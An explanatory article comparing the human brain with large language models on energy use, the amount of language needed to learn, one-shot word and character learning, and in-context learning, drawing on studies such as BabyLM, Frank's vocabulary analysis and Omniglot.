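The number of answers a model produces matters more. If Llama answered a billion questions, its training energy would come to 21.6 Wh per answer, far more than it takes to produce a short answer. With 100 billion questions, it would come to 0.22 Wh. A person can't spread the energy used in growing up over as much work. Over a career of 80,000 working hours, those first twenty years of brain energy add 44 Wh to every hour, about twice what the brain uses in the hour itself. A widely used model can therefore have low training energy per answer even though its training used thousands of times as much energy as a person's upbringing.

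Reasoning models also need additional training. In one common method, a model writes many attempts at a problem, and training reinforces those that reach the right answer. For the 32-billion-weight version of the openly available model Olmo 3, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that this stage processed about 18.7 billion tokens for the reasoning model and 564 million for the ordinary one. Writing the attempts used 87% of the energy in the reasoning model's additional training.

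### Reasoning models and agents

Google's and Altman's figures are for short answers, so they are a poor guide to how much energy newer systems use. Chung and colleagues measured the chip energy of 46 generative AI models on several kinds of task. Ordinary conversation took an average of 184 joules (0.05 Wh) per response, while difficult problems with reasoning switched on took 4,625 joules (1.3 Wh), about 25 times as much. The reasoning responses were about ten times as long. Each token also takes more energy in a long text, because the text fills more of the chip's memory and fewer requests can share the chip.

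*Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured a model's energy use on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The model used 313 kilojoules (87 Wh) per problem with reasoning on and 178 kilojoules (50 Wh) with it off. Each token took more than 50 times as much chip energy as Chung and colleagues had measured for a mid-sized model, Qwen 3 32B, with reasoning on. The models differed, but much of the gap probably arose because fewer requests shared the chips.

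Students get three hours for the exam's 15 problems. That is 12 minutes per problem, in which a brain uses 4 Wh. This is a small fraction of the 87 Wh, but close to the 4.7 Wh that *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) derives from published estimates as typical for a reasoning answer. Bahi's range is 1.1 to 34 Wh, and nine of the ten estimates behind it come from a single study that modelled the consumption of commercial systems without metering it.

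Agents are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, calling a model repeatedly and using other software. Bahi puts one task delegated to a coding agent at 150 Wh, enough to run a brain for seven and a half hours. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) measured agents doing engineering work on a small local machine. The machine drew 25 to 34 W, not much more than a brain, but attempts used a median of 79 Wh because they lasted hours.

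| Job | Energy | Time for a brain to use as much (20 W) | Time for a whole body (116 W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt (Elsworth and colleagues) | 0.24 Wh | 43 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Average ChatGPT query (Altman) | 0.34 Wh | 61 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Reasoning answer (Bahi) | 4.7 Wh | 14 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| Local engineering agent, median attempt (*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*) | 79 Wh | 4 hours | 41 minutes |
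| Task delegated to a coding agent (Bahi) | 150 Wh | 7.5 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Training Llama 3.1 405B, chips only (Meta's chip-hours) | 21.6 GWh | 123,000 years | 21,000 years |

Whether the agent is more efficient depends on how long a person would need for the same job. If a programmer would take two days, the agent uses less energy than her brain does in those 48 hours, but if she would take an hour, it uses more than her whole body does in that hour. Failed attempts also use energy, so an agent that uses 150 Wh per attempt and succeeds half the time needs 300 Wh per finished job, plus the energy someone uses to notice the failures.

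### How much computing the brain's 20 watts buy

Some comparisons are based on how much computing a brain does rather than on finished work. In 2020 Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated how many basic arithmetic operations per second a computer would need to match the brain's abilities. He thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹. His estimates based on the activity of neurons and synapses ranged from about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Advait Madhavan of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology puts the figure at 10¹⁸, which IFLScience's *The human brain runs on 20 watts of power* quotes as evidence of the brain's efficiency.

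The brain may be more or less energy-efficient than computer chips, depending on how much computation it takes to match it, which is very uncertain. The chips that trained Llama 3.1 perform roughly 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second at 700 W. If matching the brain takes 10¹³ operations per second, a hundredth of a chip would be enough, at a nominal 7 W compared with the brain's 20 W. If it takes 10¹⁷, 100 chips would be needed, and they would use 70 kW, as much as 3,500 brains. Carlsmith also warned that a computer with enough processing power would still need the right software, which may be very hard to write.

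Some engineers have tried to save energy by borrowing features of the brain. IBM's NorthPole chip keeps memory beside the circuits that do the arithmetic, so it doesn't need to fetch weights from a separate memory chip. In 2023 IBM researchers reported that NorthPole classified 25 times as many images per joule as a graphics chip made with comparable manufacturing technology. Intel's Loihi chip communicates by spikes. Chris Eliasmith, whose company tested Loihi on a small network that recognises spoken phrases, reported that the chip used 109 times less power than a graphics chip, but only five times less than a chip built for small devices. The larger figure is partly due to the graphics chip's inefficiency when it handles one small job at a time.

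None of these tests involved a leading LLM, whose weights would have to be spread over many such chips, which would then have to exchange signals. *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems* argues that a power estimate for a large brain-inspired system has to include this communication as well as the computation.

### Energy and the quality of reasoning

A single model often gives better answers when it uses more energy. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, solved 3% of a set of AIME problems with a limit of about 2,000 tokens and 46% with a limit of about 12,000. The first doubling of the limit raised the score to 14% and more than tripled the estimated energy.

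Using more energy doesn't always improve a model's score. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compared results with reasoning on and off in 44 pairs of tests, each pair using the same model and hardware. In eight pairs, reasoning used more energy and lowered the score. Reasoning tended to help least where the model already did well without it. Length limits also affected the results. DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranked last of four configurations on a mathematics test with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, but first with the highest limit.

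Energy use is an even weaker guide to reasoning quality when comparing models. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public services, a small Gemma model had the fifth-best score of 39 models while using only 0.77 Wh per query. The energy Google uses for a median Gemini prompt also fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025, mostly because the models became more efficient. Nobody has suggested that Gemini's answers became correspondingly worse, as they would have if energy measured the quality of reasoning.

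The brain's low power use also doesn't show that people reason well. The brain runs on about 20 W whether it produces a correct proof or a mistaken one, and Jamadar and colleagues' 5% is the energy used for mental effort, successful or not. Low energy use can't show that a system has understood a problem either, because recalling a memorised answer may use the least energy.

Energy use affects how thoroughly someone can test a system. Repeating a short question 100 times to see how much the answers vary takes about 24 Wh at Google's figure. Repeating a 150 Wh agent task 100 times takes 15 kWh, about as much as a 2 kW heater uses in seven and a half hours. That is manageable for one task but adds up over thousands, so testers may run long tasks only a few times each and learn less about how reliably the agent does them.

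## How much experience people and machines need

Training Llama 3.1 405B took as much energy as thousands of brains use in twenty years, partly because Meta trained the model on more than 15 trillion tokens of text. According to research cited in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026), children have heard about 50 million words by the age of five, when they handle sentence structure much as adults do.

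Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A learner driver who is ready for the test after 30 hours of lessons is more sample-efficient than one who needs 60, and her learning curve, which plots skill against experience, rises faster. Total practice doesn't measure sample efficiency, because it can include more experience than a skill required. A taxi driver with 20,000 hours at the wheel didn't need them all to learn to park. Similarly, the size of an LLM's training set is the amount of text engineers used, which may be more than the model needed for any particular skill.

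### Counting words

Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, estimate that children receive 10 million to 100 million words in early development, while many modern LLMs are trained on 1 trillion to 10 trillion. The LLMs therefore receive between 10,000 and 1 million times as many words. Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Once Upon a Time*, estimate that children have heard 100 million to 1 billion words by age 13, which is still at least 1,000 times less than those LLMs receive.

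These ratios are rough. Engineers usually count tokens, and *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) points out that token counts can't replace word counts, because one word can be several tokens. In ordinary English a token averages about three-quarters of a word, so Llama's 15 trillion tokens are roughly 11 trillion words. Training may also repeat the same text several times, while a child hears most sentences once. Nobody has settled whether a word heard on television should count as much as one a parent says while pointing at a dog.

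A bigger difficulty is that the two learners end up with different skills. Llama's training text covers organic chemistry, tax law and several programming languages, none of which a five-year-old knows. A fairer comparison would train a model on as much language as a child gets and test it on something children can do. Researchers have now done this with many small models.

### Children speed up

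In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, the psychologist Michael Frank (2026) compared how vocabulary grows in children and language models. His data on children came from checklists on which parents mark the words their child says. The sample included 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese, with at least three checklists for each child.

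Frank's model treats each word as a bucket. Every time a child hears the word, a drop falls in, and when the bucket is full, she can say it. Mathematically, the odds that she says a given word are proportional to her age raised to some power. An exponent of 1 means that the drops stay the same size and she learns steadily, while a higher one means that the drops grow, so each new hearing teaches her more than earlier ones did.

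The best-fitting exponents ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across the five datasets. Suppose a child has a 9% chance of saying a certain word at 18 months. Her chance at 24 months would be 12% with an exponent of 1 and 68% with an exponent of 10.6. With an exponent of 1, the model predicted that many common early words would go unlearned until adolescence.

For comparison, Frank trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model OpenAI designed in 2019, on up to 24 million words of recorded family speech, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. The software split this into 47 million tokens, nearly two per word, so the usual estimate of three-quarters of a word per token doesn't apply here. He tracked how well the models predicted 609 words from the parents' checklists. The exponents clustered around 1, both within a single training run and across separate models trained on increasingly large samples.

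The models' errors followed a power law, as do those of much larger LLMs. Some error is unavoidable, because nobody can predict every word of a conversation. Frank's figures imply that each doubling of the data removed about 20% of the remaining avoidable error, so halving that error would take almost nine times as much text. If rare situations follow the same pattern, they are the hardest to learn well, because there may not be nine times as many examples of them to collect.

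Frank suggests that children speed up because their memory improves and they recognise words faster as they get older, and because they use the language they already know to work out new words. He doubts that parents cause this by starting with simple sentences, since parents don't usually adjust their speech so finely, and training models on simpler text first doesn't help them.

The finding comes from a statistical fit, not an experiment. Age stands in for experience, so a toddler's growing control of her tongue could look like faster word learning. Frank acknowledges that the checklists partly reflect general speaking ability. The two measures also differ, since parents reported what children said, while the models were scored on how well they predicted a word. All the models were small, so the result doesn't show how a model trained on a thousand times as much text would respond to more.

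### Models trained on a child's share of words

Feng and colleagues trained small models on transcripts from 20 families who had recorded video from their children's point of view. The largest family's transcripts had about 725,000 tokens and all 20 families' had 2.8 million, which is much less than a child hears. One test measured how often the models gave the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-2 averaged 55% after training on one family's transcripts and scored 67% after training on all 20 families'. On a test of everyday knowledge, it scored about 50% however much of the data it was trained on. This may be because parents seldom tell a toddler that a cup falls when she lets go of it, since she can see that.

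Feng and Frank's *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026), a follow-up with more recordings, examined how far such learning carries over from one home to another. The researchers trained 144 models, each on 100,000 words from one of 16 children's homes, and tested each model on new speech from all 16. Every child's models predicted that child's home better than the others. About 95% of the advantage came from words absent from a model's training data, which made up only 6% of the words tested. These words probably included family names and household terms. The advantage was smaller but still present in recordings made 6 to 12 months later.

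Even a program that just counts sequences of up to five words showed this specialisation, with nearly the same pattern of transfer between homes. On the family recordings, GPT-2 needed somewhere between 400,000 and 800,000 words to predict better than the counting program, even after the researchers had tuned its training. Models trained on a sample of the same size that mixed 18 children's speech were better at predicting the whole group's speech, but showed no clear gain in grammar. Children also learn from one household's peculiar sample, yet they can soon talk to strangers. The researchers did not test their models on a completely new child.

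### What the BabyLM challenge has found

Since 2023 the BabyLM challenge has invited researchers to train the best model they can on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. For 2026 the organisers added a competition in English, Dutch and Chinese, which Gul, Cotterell and colleagues announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026).

GPT-BERT, the best model that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, scored 81% on a widely used grammar test of 67,000 sentence pairs after training on 10 million words, and 86% after training on 100 million. Individual people score roughly 90%, which is fairly close, but the models do much worse on the rarer constructions that linguists argue about. For example, English speakers turn "The boy who is smiling can sing" into a question by moving "can" to the front, which gives "Can the boy who is smiling sing?" A simpler rule would move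 the first auxiliary verb and give "Is the boy who smiling can sing?" Models trained on family speech failed to follow the rule English speakers use. On questions, GPT-2 was hardly better than chance whether it was trained on 10 million words or 50 million.

Wilcox (2025) concluded from the first challenge that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized dataset, though not yet through humanlike mechanisms. Bazin and colleagues are more sceptical and object in particular to the repeated passes, since ten passes through 100 million words amount to a billion words of exposure. The organisers have defended repetition by arguing that people can revisit their memories of what they heard, but Bazin and colleagues reply that nobody has justified treating memory as equivalent to hearing everything again.

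*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, by Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), reports on 32 models. In the 100-million-word competition, the winner on language tasks scored 58.4, below the 63.0 scored by a version of the previous year's winner, GPT-BERT, which the organisers used as a baseline. In the 10-million-word competition, the winner narrowly beat the baselines, by 58.3 to 57.3.

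### What a child inherits

Inheritance is one explanation for how efficiently children learn. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued in the 1960s that the sentences children hear fit endless grammars, so children must be born with limits on which ones they consider. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued more broadly that much of what animals can do comes from wiring that their genes specify, and that learning builds on it. A foal, for example, walks within hours of birth, too soon to have learned by trial and error.

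The models' trouble with questions fits Chomsky's view, but it could also come from lacking almost anything else that children have. Bazin and colleagues say that the BabyLM results neither refute inborn grammar nor show that it is necessary. Full-sized LLMs, which have no grammar built in, form such questions correctly after training on far more text. The skill can therefore be learned without inborn grammar, though inborn grammar may be why children need so much less language to learn it.

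Whatever children inherit has to fit in the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, so each letter holds two bits and the total is about 750 megabytes. Zador estimated that listing every connection in a human brain would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The genome must therefore hold compact rules for growing the connections, such as "cells of this type connect to nearby cells of that type".

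Compact rules can still pass on a good deal of skill. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, compressed the weights of trained networks by several orders of magnitude and used the compressed description to build new networks. Before any training, the new networks could perform nearly as well as the fully trained ones. On complex problems, they were also better at learning related tasks. The tasks were much simpler than language, so the experiment shows only that the mechanism can work.

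### Was evolution the human's pretraining?

Some people object to comparing word counts because evolution trained the human brain over hundreds of millions of years. They argue that a newborn should be compared with a trained LLM, not with a network of random weights. This is partly right, since a baby may already have some of the common-sense expectations that a network with random weights has to learn from text. Counting only the words since birth leaves out what evolution contributed to the child's ability to learn quickly.

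But the genome is a poor match for a trained model's weights. At two bytes each, Llama's 405 billion weights take up 810 gigabytes, about a thousand times as much as the genome, which also encodes the rest of the body. The genome also acquires information differently. Natural selection favours genes whose carriers have more surviving offspring, but it does not write the words or facts a person learned into her children's DNA. A baby adopted from Korea by Norwegian parents grows up speaking Norwegian, but she has to learn every word of it, and the name of the capital, in her own lifetime.

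An LLM gets those words and facts from pretraining. Evolution is more like what engineers do before training starts, when they choose the network's design, learning rule and starting weights. It may explain why a child learns so much from 50 million words, but it doesn't increase the number of words the child receives.

### Sight and sound

In 2024 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that counting words leaves out most of a child's experience. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun assumed that the two million fibres of the child's optic nerves each carry ten bytes a second, which gives about 10¹⁵ bytes, or 50 times the text used to train the largest LLMs of the time. In later talks he assumed one byte a second, and the totals for the child and the LLM were roughly equal.

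The byte count measures how much data comes in, not how much anyone can learn from it. At LeCun's first rate, an hour of looking at the ceiling delivers 72 gigabytes. Children also don't need sight to learn language. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman showed in *Language and Experience* (1985) that blind children can learn to talk much as sighted children do, and even use words like "look" and "see" sensibly.

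Sight can help a learner connect words to things. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned to match video frames with what people were saying at the time. Given a word and four pictures from the child's world, it chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On photographs of unfamiliar examples, it scored only about 35%. The video covered about 1% of the child's waking hours, so the experiment shows that a fairly simple network can learn to match some words to things from very little experience, but not that it learns as a child does.

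The third BabyLM challenge received only one entry that learned from images as well as text, and it scored below the organisers' own models. Charpentier and colleagues suspect that the image data they supplied held entrants back, so this result is weak evidence against the value of sight.

### Choosing what to learn

Children also influence what they experience. A toddler points at a dog, and somebody names it. She gains more control by moving around and handling things. A model trained on text lacks this control.

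Many BabyLM teams have tried arranging the training text from simple to complex, with no consistent gain. Adjusting the training to the model's own mistakes has worked better. The model that won the 10-million-word competition learned by filling in hidden words, and its training more often hid the words it predicted poorly. But it scored 8.4 on measures of how closely its behaviour resembled people's, against 19.8 for plain GPT-2. Its training was also limited to sentences already in its dataset, while a child can ask for something new.

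### Conversation and feedback

Most children learn to talk from people who answer them, so several teams have tried training models on dialogue. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 10 million words of conversation between children and their caregivers. It scored 56% on the main grammar test, compared with 72% for a baseline model, but was better at telling a child's real reply from a random one (64% against 58%). Further training to prefer real replies raised this to 68%. The team also tried rewarding the model when a larger "teacher" model rated its replies highly or when they resembled the teacher's own, but all four versions of that reward slightly lowered the score. None of the extra training clearly improved grammar.

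Feedback worked better for storytelling. Mayer Martins and colleagues had a small model write stories, and Llama 3.1 8B rated each one for readability, coherence and creativity. After about a million words of this interaction, a model first trained on 90 million words of ordinary text scored higher than one trained on 500 million words without feedback. The model also became slightly better at keeping track of where things are in a story (33.1% against 30.3%), but most other scores barely changed.

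The same Llama model acted as the teacher, giving feedback, and produced the final ratings, so some of the gain may come from learning what that model rates highly. The method also needs enough ordinary training first. After only 20 million words of it, feedback made the stories longer, which earned a bonus, but the teacher still rated them close to zero. The word count excludes the enormous amount of text used to train the teacher, although a count of the words a child hears also excludes everything her parents had to learn.

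Charpentier and colleagues judge that, on the whole, interaction does not yet work as well as simply training on text. For 2026, BabyLM dropped interaction as a separate competition and allowed it in the main ones. It is also uncertain how much children depend on teaching. Bazin and colleagues cite a study of the Tsimane, a people in Bolivia who farm and forage, which found that adults speak very little to young children. Studies of children learning English found that speech directed at the child matters a lot and overheard speech only a little.

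### Better learning rules and limited data

The brain may have a better way of learning from each sentence. BabyLM's most consistent result is that changing a network's design or training task helps more than most other changes. GPT-2 learns only to predict the next word, while GPT-BERT also learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. GPT-BERT scored 81% on the main grammar test after 10 million words, and GPT-2 scored 75% after 100 million. The training task doesn't explain the whole difference, because GPT-BERT's developers also chose a different mix of text, some of it written by another language model.

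Children learn words faster as they go, but no small model has yet acquired the ability that would most resemble this, which is to get better at learning. An LLM can learn a new task from examples in its input, but Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the circuits for this develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Children start learning words quickly long before they have heard that many.

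AI companies have a practical interest in the same problem, because computing power is growing much faster than the supply of human text. The simplest remedy is to reuse the text. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) found that up to four passes were almost as useful as the same amount of new text, but the benefit of further passes soon faded. BabyLM is a convenient place to test other remedies because its rules limit the number of words and passes but not the computation, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes. More computation isn't enough by itself. Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between how much a team used and how well its model did in the two text-only competitions of the third BabyLM challenge.

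In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how much a developer could get out of 200 million tokens of text with unlimited computing power. Using larger networks and more passes over the text eventually made the results worse, because the networks began to memorise it. The researchers prevented this by making the penalty on large weights about 30 times stronger than usual. They then trained several networks separately and averaged their predictions. At its limit, they estimated, this method would match a standard one given about five times as much data. A single smaller network trained to imitate the group kept most of the gain from averaging.

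The researchers expect the saving to continue with larger datasets. If it held at Llama's scale, the model would have needed about 3 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, which is still roughly 45,000 times as many words as a five-year-old has heard.

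## Learning from one or a few examples

A child can sometimes pick up a new word after hearing it once. This is called one-shot learning: acquiring a usable new concept or skill from a single example. The term covers three abilities that work differently: recognising a new category, such as a fruit seen once before; remembering a single event, such as where one parked this morning; and working out an unfamiliar task, such as buying a ticket from a foreign machine.

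### New words after one hearing

In the 1970s the psychologists Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett arranged for 3-year-olds to hear an unfamiliar colour word in passing. An adult showed each child two trays that differed only in colour, one red and one olive green, and asked for "the chromium one", not the red one. About a week later, 8 of the 19 children could pick out the right object from nine, according to Wojcik (2013), in *Remembering New Words*. Ten weeks after that, the children heard the word twice more, and 10 of the 19 then passed.

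Psychologists call the quick first step in learning a word fast mapping. Carey and Bartlett's *Acquiring a Single New Word* (1978) describes it as only a small fraction of learning a word, though many remember the experiment as showing that children learn words in one go. In the pilot study, many children still had only part of the meaning of "chromium", the word used for olive green, after four months. Some treated it as another word for green or brown, and others seemed sure that olive had its own name but couldn't remember it. In *Beyond Fast Mapping*, Carey (2011) counted only 2 children out of 34, across two studies, who had fully learned the word's meaning.

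Children also forget new words quickly. In a common test, an experimenter puts an unfamiliar object beside familiar ones and asks for "the dax". Most children choose the unfamiliar object, apparently because the others already have names. Wojcik describes an experiment by Horst and Samuelson in which 2-year-olds could not pick out the right object five minutes later if the alternatives were equally new to them. Earlier studies had found that toddlers remembered words for a day or more, but most had tested them with one new object among familiar ones, so the children could succeed just by choosing the new one.

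How a child first encounters a word strongly affects how long they remember it. The 2-year-olds did remember the word for five minutes when an adult named the object directly. *Where's the Advantage?* (2021) found that both children and adults forgot words faster when they had worked them out by elimination. In a study of 3-year-olds by Vlach and Sandhofer, about 70% knew a new word immediately after hearing it, just over 30% a week later and just over 10% after a month. When the experimenter shook the object, repeated the word and had the children say it, just over 60% still knew it after a month. These results fit Frank's picture, in which each hearing of a word adds a drop to a bucket, better than the idea that one hearing is enough.

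### How the brain stores a single event

To remember something that happened once, a brain has to change its synapses quickly, but quick changes can damage what the same synapses already store. In *Why there are complementary learning systems in the hippocampus and neocortex* (1995), McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly argued that the brain avoids this damage with two systems. The hippocampus records an episode quickly. The cortex, which holds general knowledge, changes only a little at a time, as the hippocampus replays recent episodes among older ones.

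An artificial network can lose old knowledge when it learns something new quickly. Researchers demonstrated this with a network that had learned facts about animals and plants. When they taught it only about penguins, which are birds that swim but can't fly, it learned quickly but lost some of what it knew about other animals. When they mixed the penguin facts with the old ones, it learned more slowly and kept its other knowledge.

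The theory also fits the case of Henry Molaison, whose surgeon removed much of both hippocampi in 1953 to treat his epilepsy. He still remembered much of his earlier life, but he could form hardly any lasting memories of new events.

The classic theory of how synapses learn, proposed by the psychologist Donald Hebb in 1949, is that a connection between two neurons grows stronger when one repeatedly helps the other to fire. *Rapid memory encoding in a recurrent network model* points out that this need for repetition is hard to reconcile with memory for events, because an event happens only once.

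In 2017 neuroscientists found a faster learning rule in mice running laps on a treadmill. Many neurons in the hippocampus are place cells, which fire when the animal reaches a particular spot. The researchers recorded from previously silent neurons. After one had a plateau potential, a voltage surge that lasts much longer than a spike, it fired on later laps around the place where the surge had happened. This change took an average of 1.4 laps with a surge when the surges arose naturally. The researchers used about five such laps when they triggered the surges themselves.

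As experimenters usually test it, Hebb's rule requires the two neurons to be active within tens of milliseconds of each other. The surge strengthened inputs that had been active up to several seconds before or after it, even though they hadn't made the neuron fire. It favoured the earlier inputs, so on later laps the neuron began firing before the mouse reached the spot. Firing early could help the animal anticipate what comes next.

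A synapse can change in one step without the animal learning on its first try. In *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations*, silent neurons in mice learning a task became place cells within a single lap, but that lap came, on average, only after about 23 laps of running. The fast system also overwrites some of what it has stored. Milstein, Li and colleagues, in *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations*, found that a surge near a neuron's existing place field can reshape the field by strengthening some inputs and weakening others.

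Extending this rule from a mouse's position on a treadmill to a person's memory of a conversation is a big step, but *A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity* (2025) offers some theoretical support for it. Its computer model uses the rule to store a pattern after one exposure and can recall the pattern from a fragment. The model needs only two strengths per synapse, far fewer than the 26 that Bartol and colleagues estimated.

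### Recognising a character seen once

*Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015), by Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, is the best-known comparison of how people and machines learn new categories. It uses Omniglot, a dataset the three researchers collected of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 writing systems. In the main test, a person or program saw one image of an unfamiliar character and had to find another drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. Random guessing would be wrong 95% of the time.

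| Learner | Preparation | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| People | Ordinary experience of writing | 4.5% |
| Program model | 30 other alphabets | 3.3% |
| Program model | 5 other alphabets (two different sets) | 4.3% and 4.0% |
| Siamese network, designed for one-shot comparison | 30 other alphabets, with altered copies of the images | 8.0% |
| Standard convolutional network | 30 other alphabets | 13.5% |
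| Standard convolutional network | 5 other alphabets (the same two sets) | 24.0% and 22.3% |

The 40 human participants answered quickly and earned nothing extra for accuracy, so people can probably do better than 4.5%.

The program model treats a character as a set of instructions for a pen. To generate one, it selects a number of strokes and builds each from a library of short movements. It then sets where each stroke begins, which can be at the start or end of an earlier stroke, somewhere along it, or independently of earlier strokes. A capital T could be a horizontal stroke followed by a vertical one that starts halfway along it. Finally, the model adds some hand wobble and turns the path into ink.

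To recognise a character, the model infers the instructions most likely to have produced the picture. It then checks how well those instructions, with some variation, could produce each of the 20 candidates. Another person's T may be taller or slanted, but the same two strokes can still produce it. When the researchers limited the model to one stroke per character, its error rate rose to 14.0%.

The model's library came from the 30 other alphabets, including recordings of people drawing them. It learned the new character from one example, but it had already learned a good deal about handwriting. The researchers also removed what it had learned about how drawings of the same character vary, and its error rate rose to 11.0%.

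Researchers soon reported better scores for neural networks, often on easier tests. In *The Omniglot challenge*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) complained that many researchers had mixed characters from different alphabets, which makes them easier to tell apart, and had enlarged the training set with rotated copies. Under those conditions, a prototypical network had an error rate of 4.0%. Its error rate was 13.7% on the original test, and about 30% on that test after training on only five alphabets.

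Papers disagree about the record on the original test. *Local Contrast Learning* (2018) reported a network with a 1.1% error rate, yet *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) still described the program model as the one to beat when researchers add no altered images. But Zou and Kurtz (2024), in *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for 'True' One-Shot Concept Learning*, consider deep learning close to optimal at recognising Omniglot characters, so this test no longer separates people from machines.

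Recognition was one of five tasks in the original challenge, which also included drawing new examples of a character and inventing new characters for an alphabet. Lake and his co-authors wanted a single model to do all five. Their program model drew new examples so well that judges identified the machine's drawings only 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Neural networks were slower to catch up on drawing. *Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023) found that the image-generating networks of the time were still worse than people at making drawings that were both original and recognisable.

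Researchers also disagree about whether a system with so much preparation is really learning from one example. Zou and Kurtz built a model that learns from a single image with no earlier training. It recognises characters well, though not as well as the best networks, and judges could seldom tell its drawings from people's. It does have some built-in assumptions, such as that a character is made up of a few stroke-like clusters of ink. Lake and his colleagues reply that people never learn anything from scratch either. They prefer to test a model by giving it about as much background as a person has, perhaps a few alphabets, and then one example to learn from.

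### A made-up word in an LLM's input

An LLM can use a new word after reading one definition of it. This is in-context learning, in which an LLM uses examples or explanations in its input to do a new task, with no change to its weights. Suppose someone types: "To morvel means to walk backwards. When Ben morvels down a corridor, he faces the way he". The LLM is likely to continue with "came", even though "morvel" was probably not in its training data.

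The software first splits the text into tokens, so "morvels" may become "mor", "vel" and "s". The network then processes the tokens through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every token take in information from earlier ones, and the weights determine which earlier tokens matter most. When the network processes "morvels", attention can bring in information from the first "morvel" and the definition that followed. Later layers combine this with information about walking stored in the weights, including that someone going backwards faces where he has been. As a result, "came" scores higher than "is", which would have begun the phrase "is going".

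If the user opens a new conversation without the definition, "morvel" is meaningless to the model again. The children in Carey and Bartlett's experiment had only a vague idea of what "chromium" meant, but some of them still had it weeks later.

Instead of defining a task, people often give an LLM several worked examples, such as three film reviews marked positive or negative, followed by an unmarked one. The model may learn less from these than it seems to. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues replaced the correct labels with random ones, and accuracy barely fell. The examples had mainly shown the models which familiar task to do and how to set out the answer. A made-up word is a better test of learning from examples because the model can't already know its meaning.

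### Where in-context learning comes from

In-context learning develops during pretraining. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a kind of circuit that partly explains this ability. The circuit finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the score of the token that followed it. If "vel" followed "mor" earlier in the text, the circuit predicts "vel" after the next "mor". These circuits form quite suddenly during training, just as the model becomes much better at using earlier text.

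The researchers showed that the copying circuits cause much of the improvement in very small models, but their evidence for large models was mostly that the circuits and the improvement appear together. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that larger models rely more on other components, which represent the task the examples share, such as giving the opposite of each word. Many of these components began as copying circuits earlier in training.

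In-context learning also depends on the training data. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on sequences of Omniglot characters and labels. In-context learning developed when characters appeared in bursts and many were rare. When the characters were spread evenly, the networks stored the labels in their weights instead. Ordinary text also has bursts and many rare words. A reader may see a name ten times in one news story and never again, so remembering it for the length of the story is more useful than storing it permanently.

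A broader account treats pretraining as a form of meta-learning, the training method that helped the small networks learn "same or different". On this account, each document is a small learning problem with its own names and style, and a network that adapts to each one predicts better. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) showed in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* that a network can learn a general method this way. They trained one on examples from randomly chosen linear functions. Given examples from a new function, it predicted about as well as least squares, the standard statistical method. But that network was trained only on linear functions, so the experiment doesn't prove that LLMs acquire equally general methods from text.

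These explanations are compatible. Text rewards a network for adapting to what it has just read, and the circuits are how it does so.

### Making new knowledge last

To make new knowledge permanent, engineers can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. This changes weights that also support older skills, so it can damage those skills. In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network to add one to a number and then to add two. Training on the second set of sums erased most of what the network had learned from the first. Mixing in old examples helps, as it did with the penguins, but engineers need to have kept suitable examples and must use computing power to train on them again.

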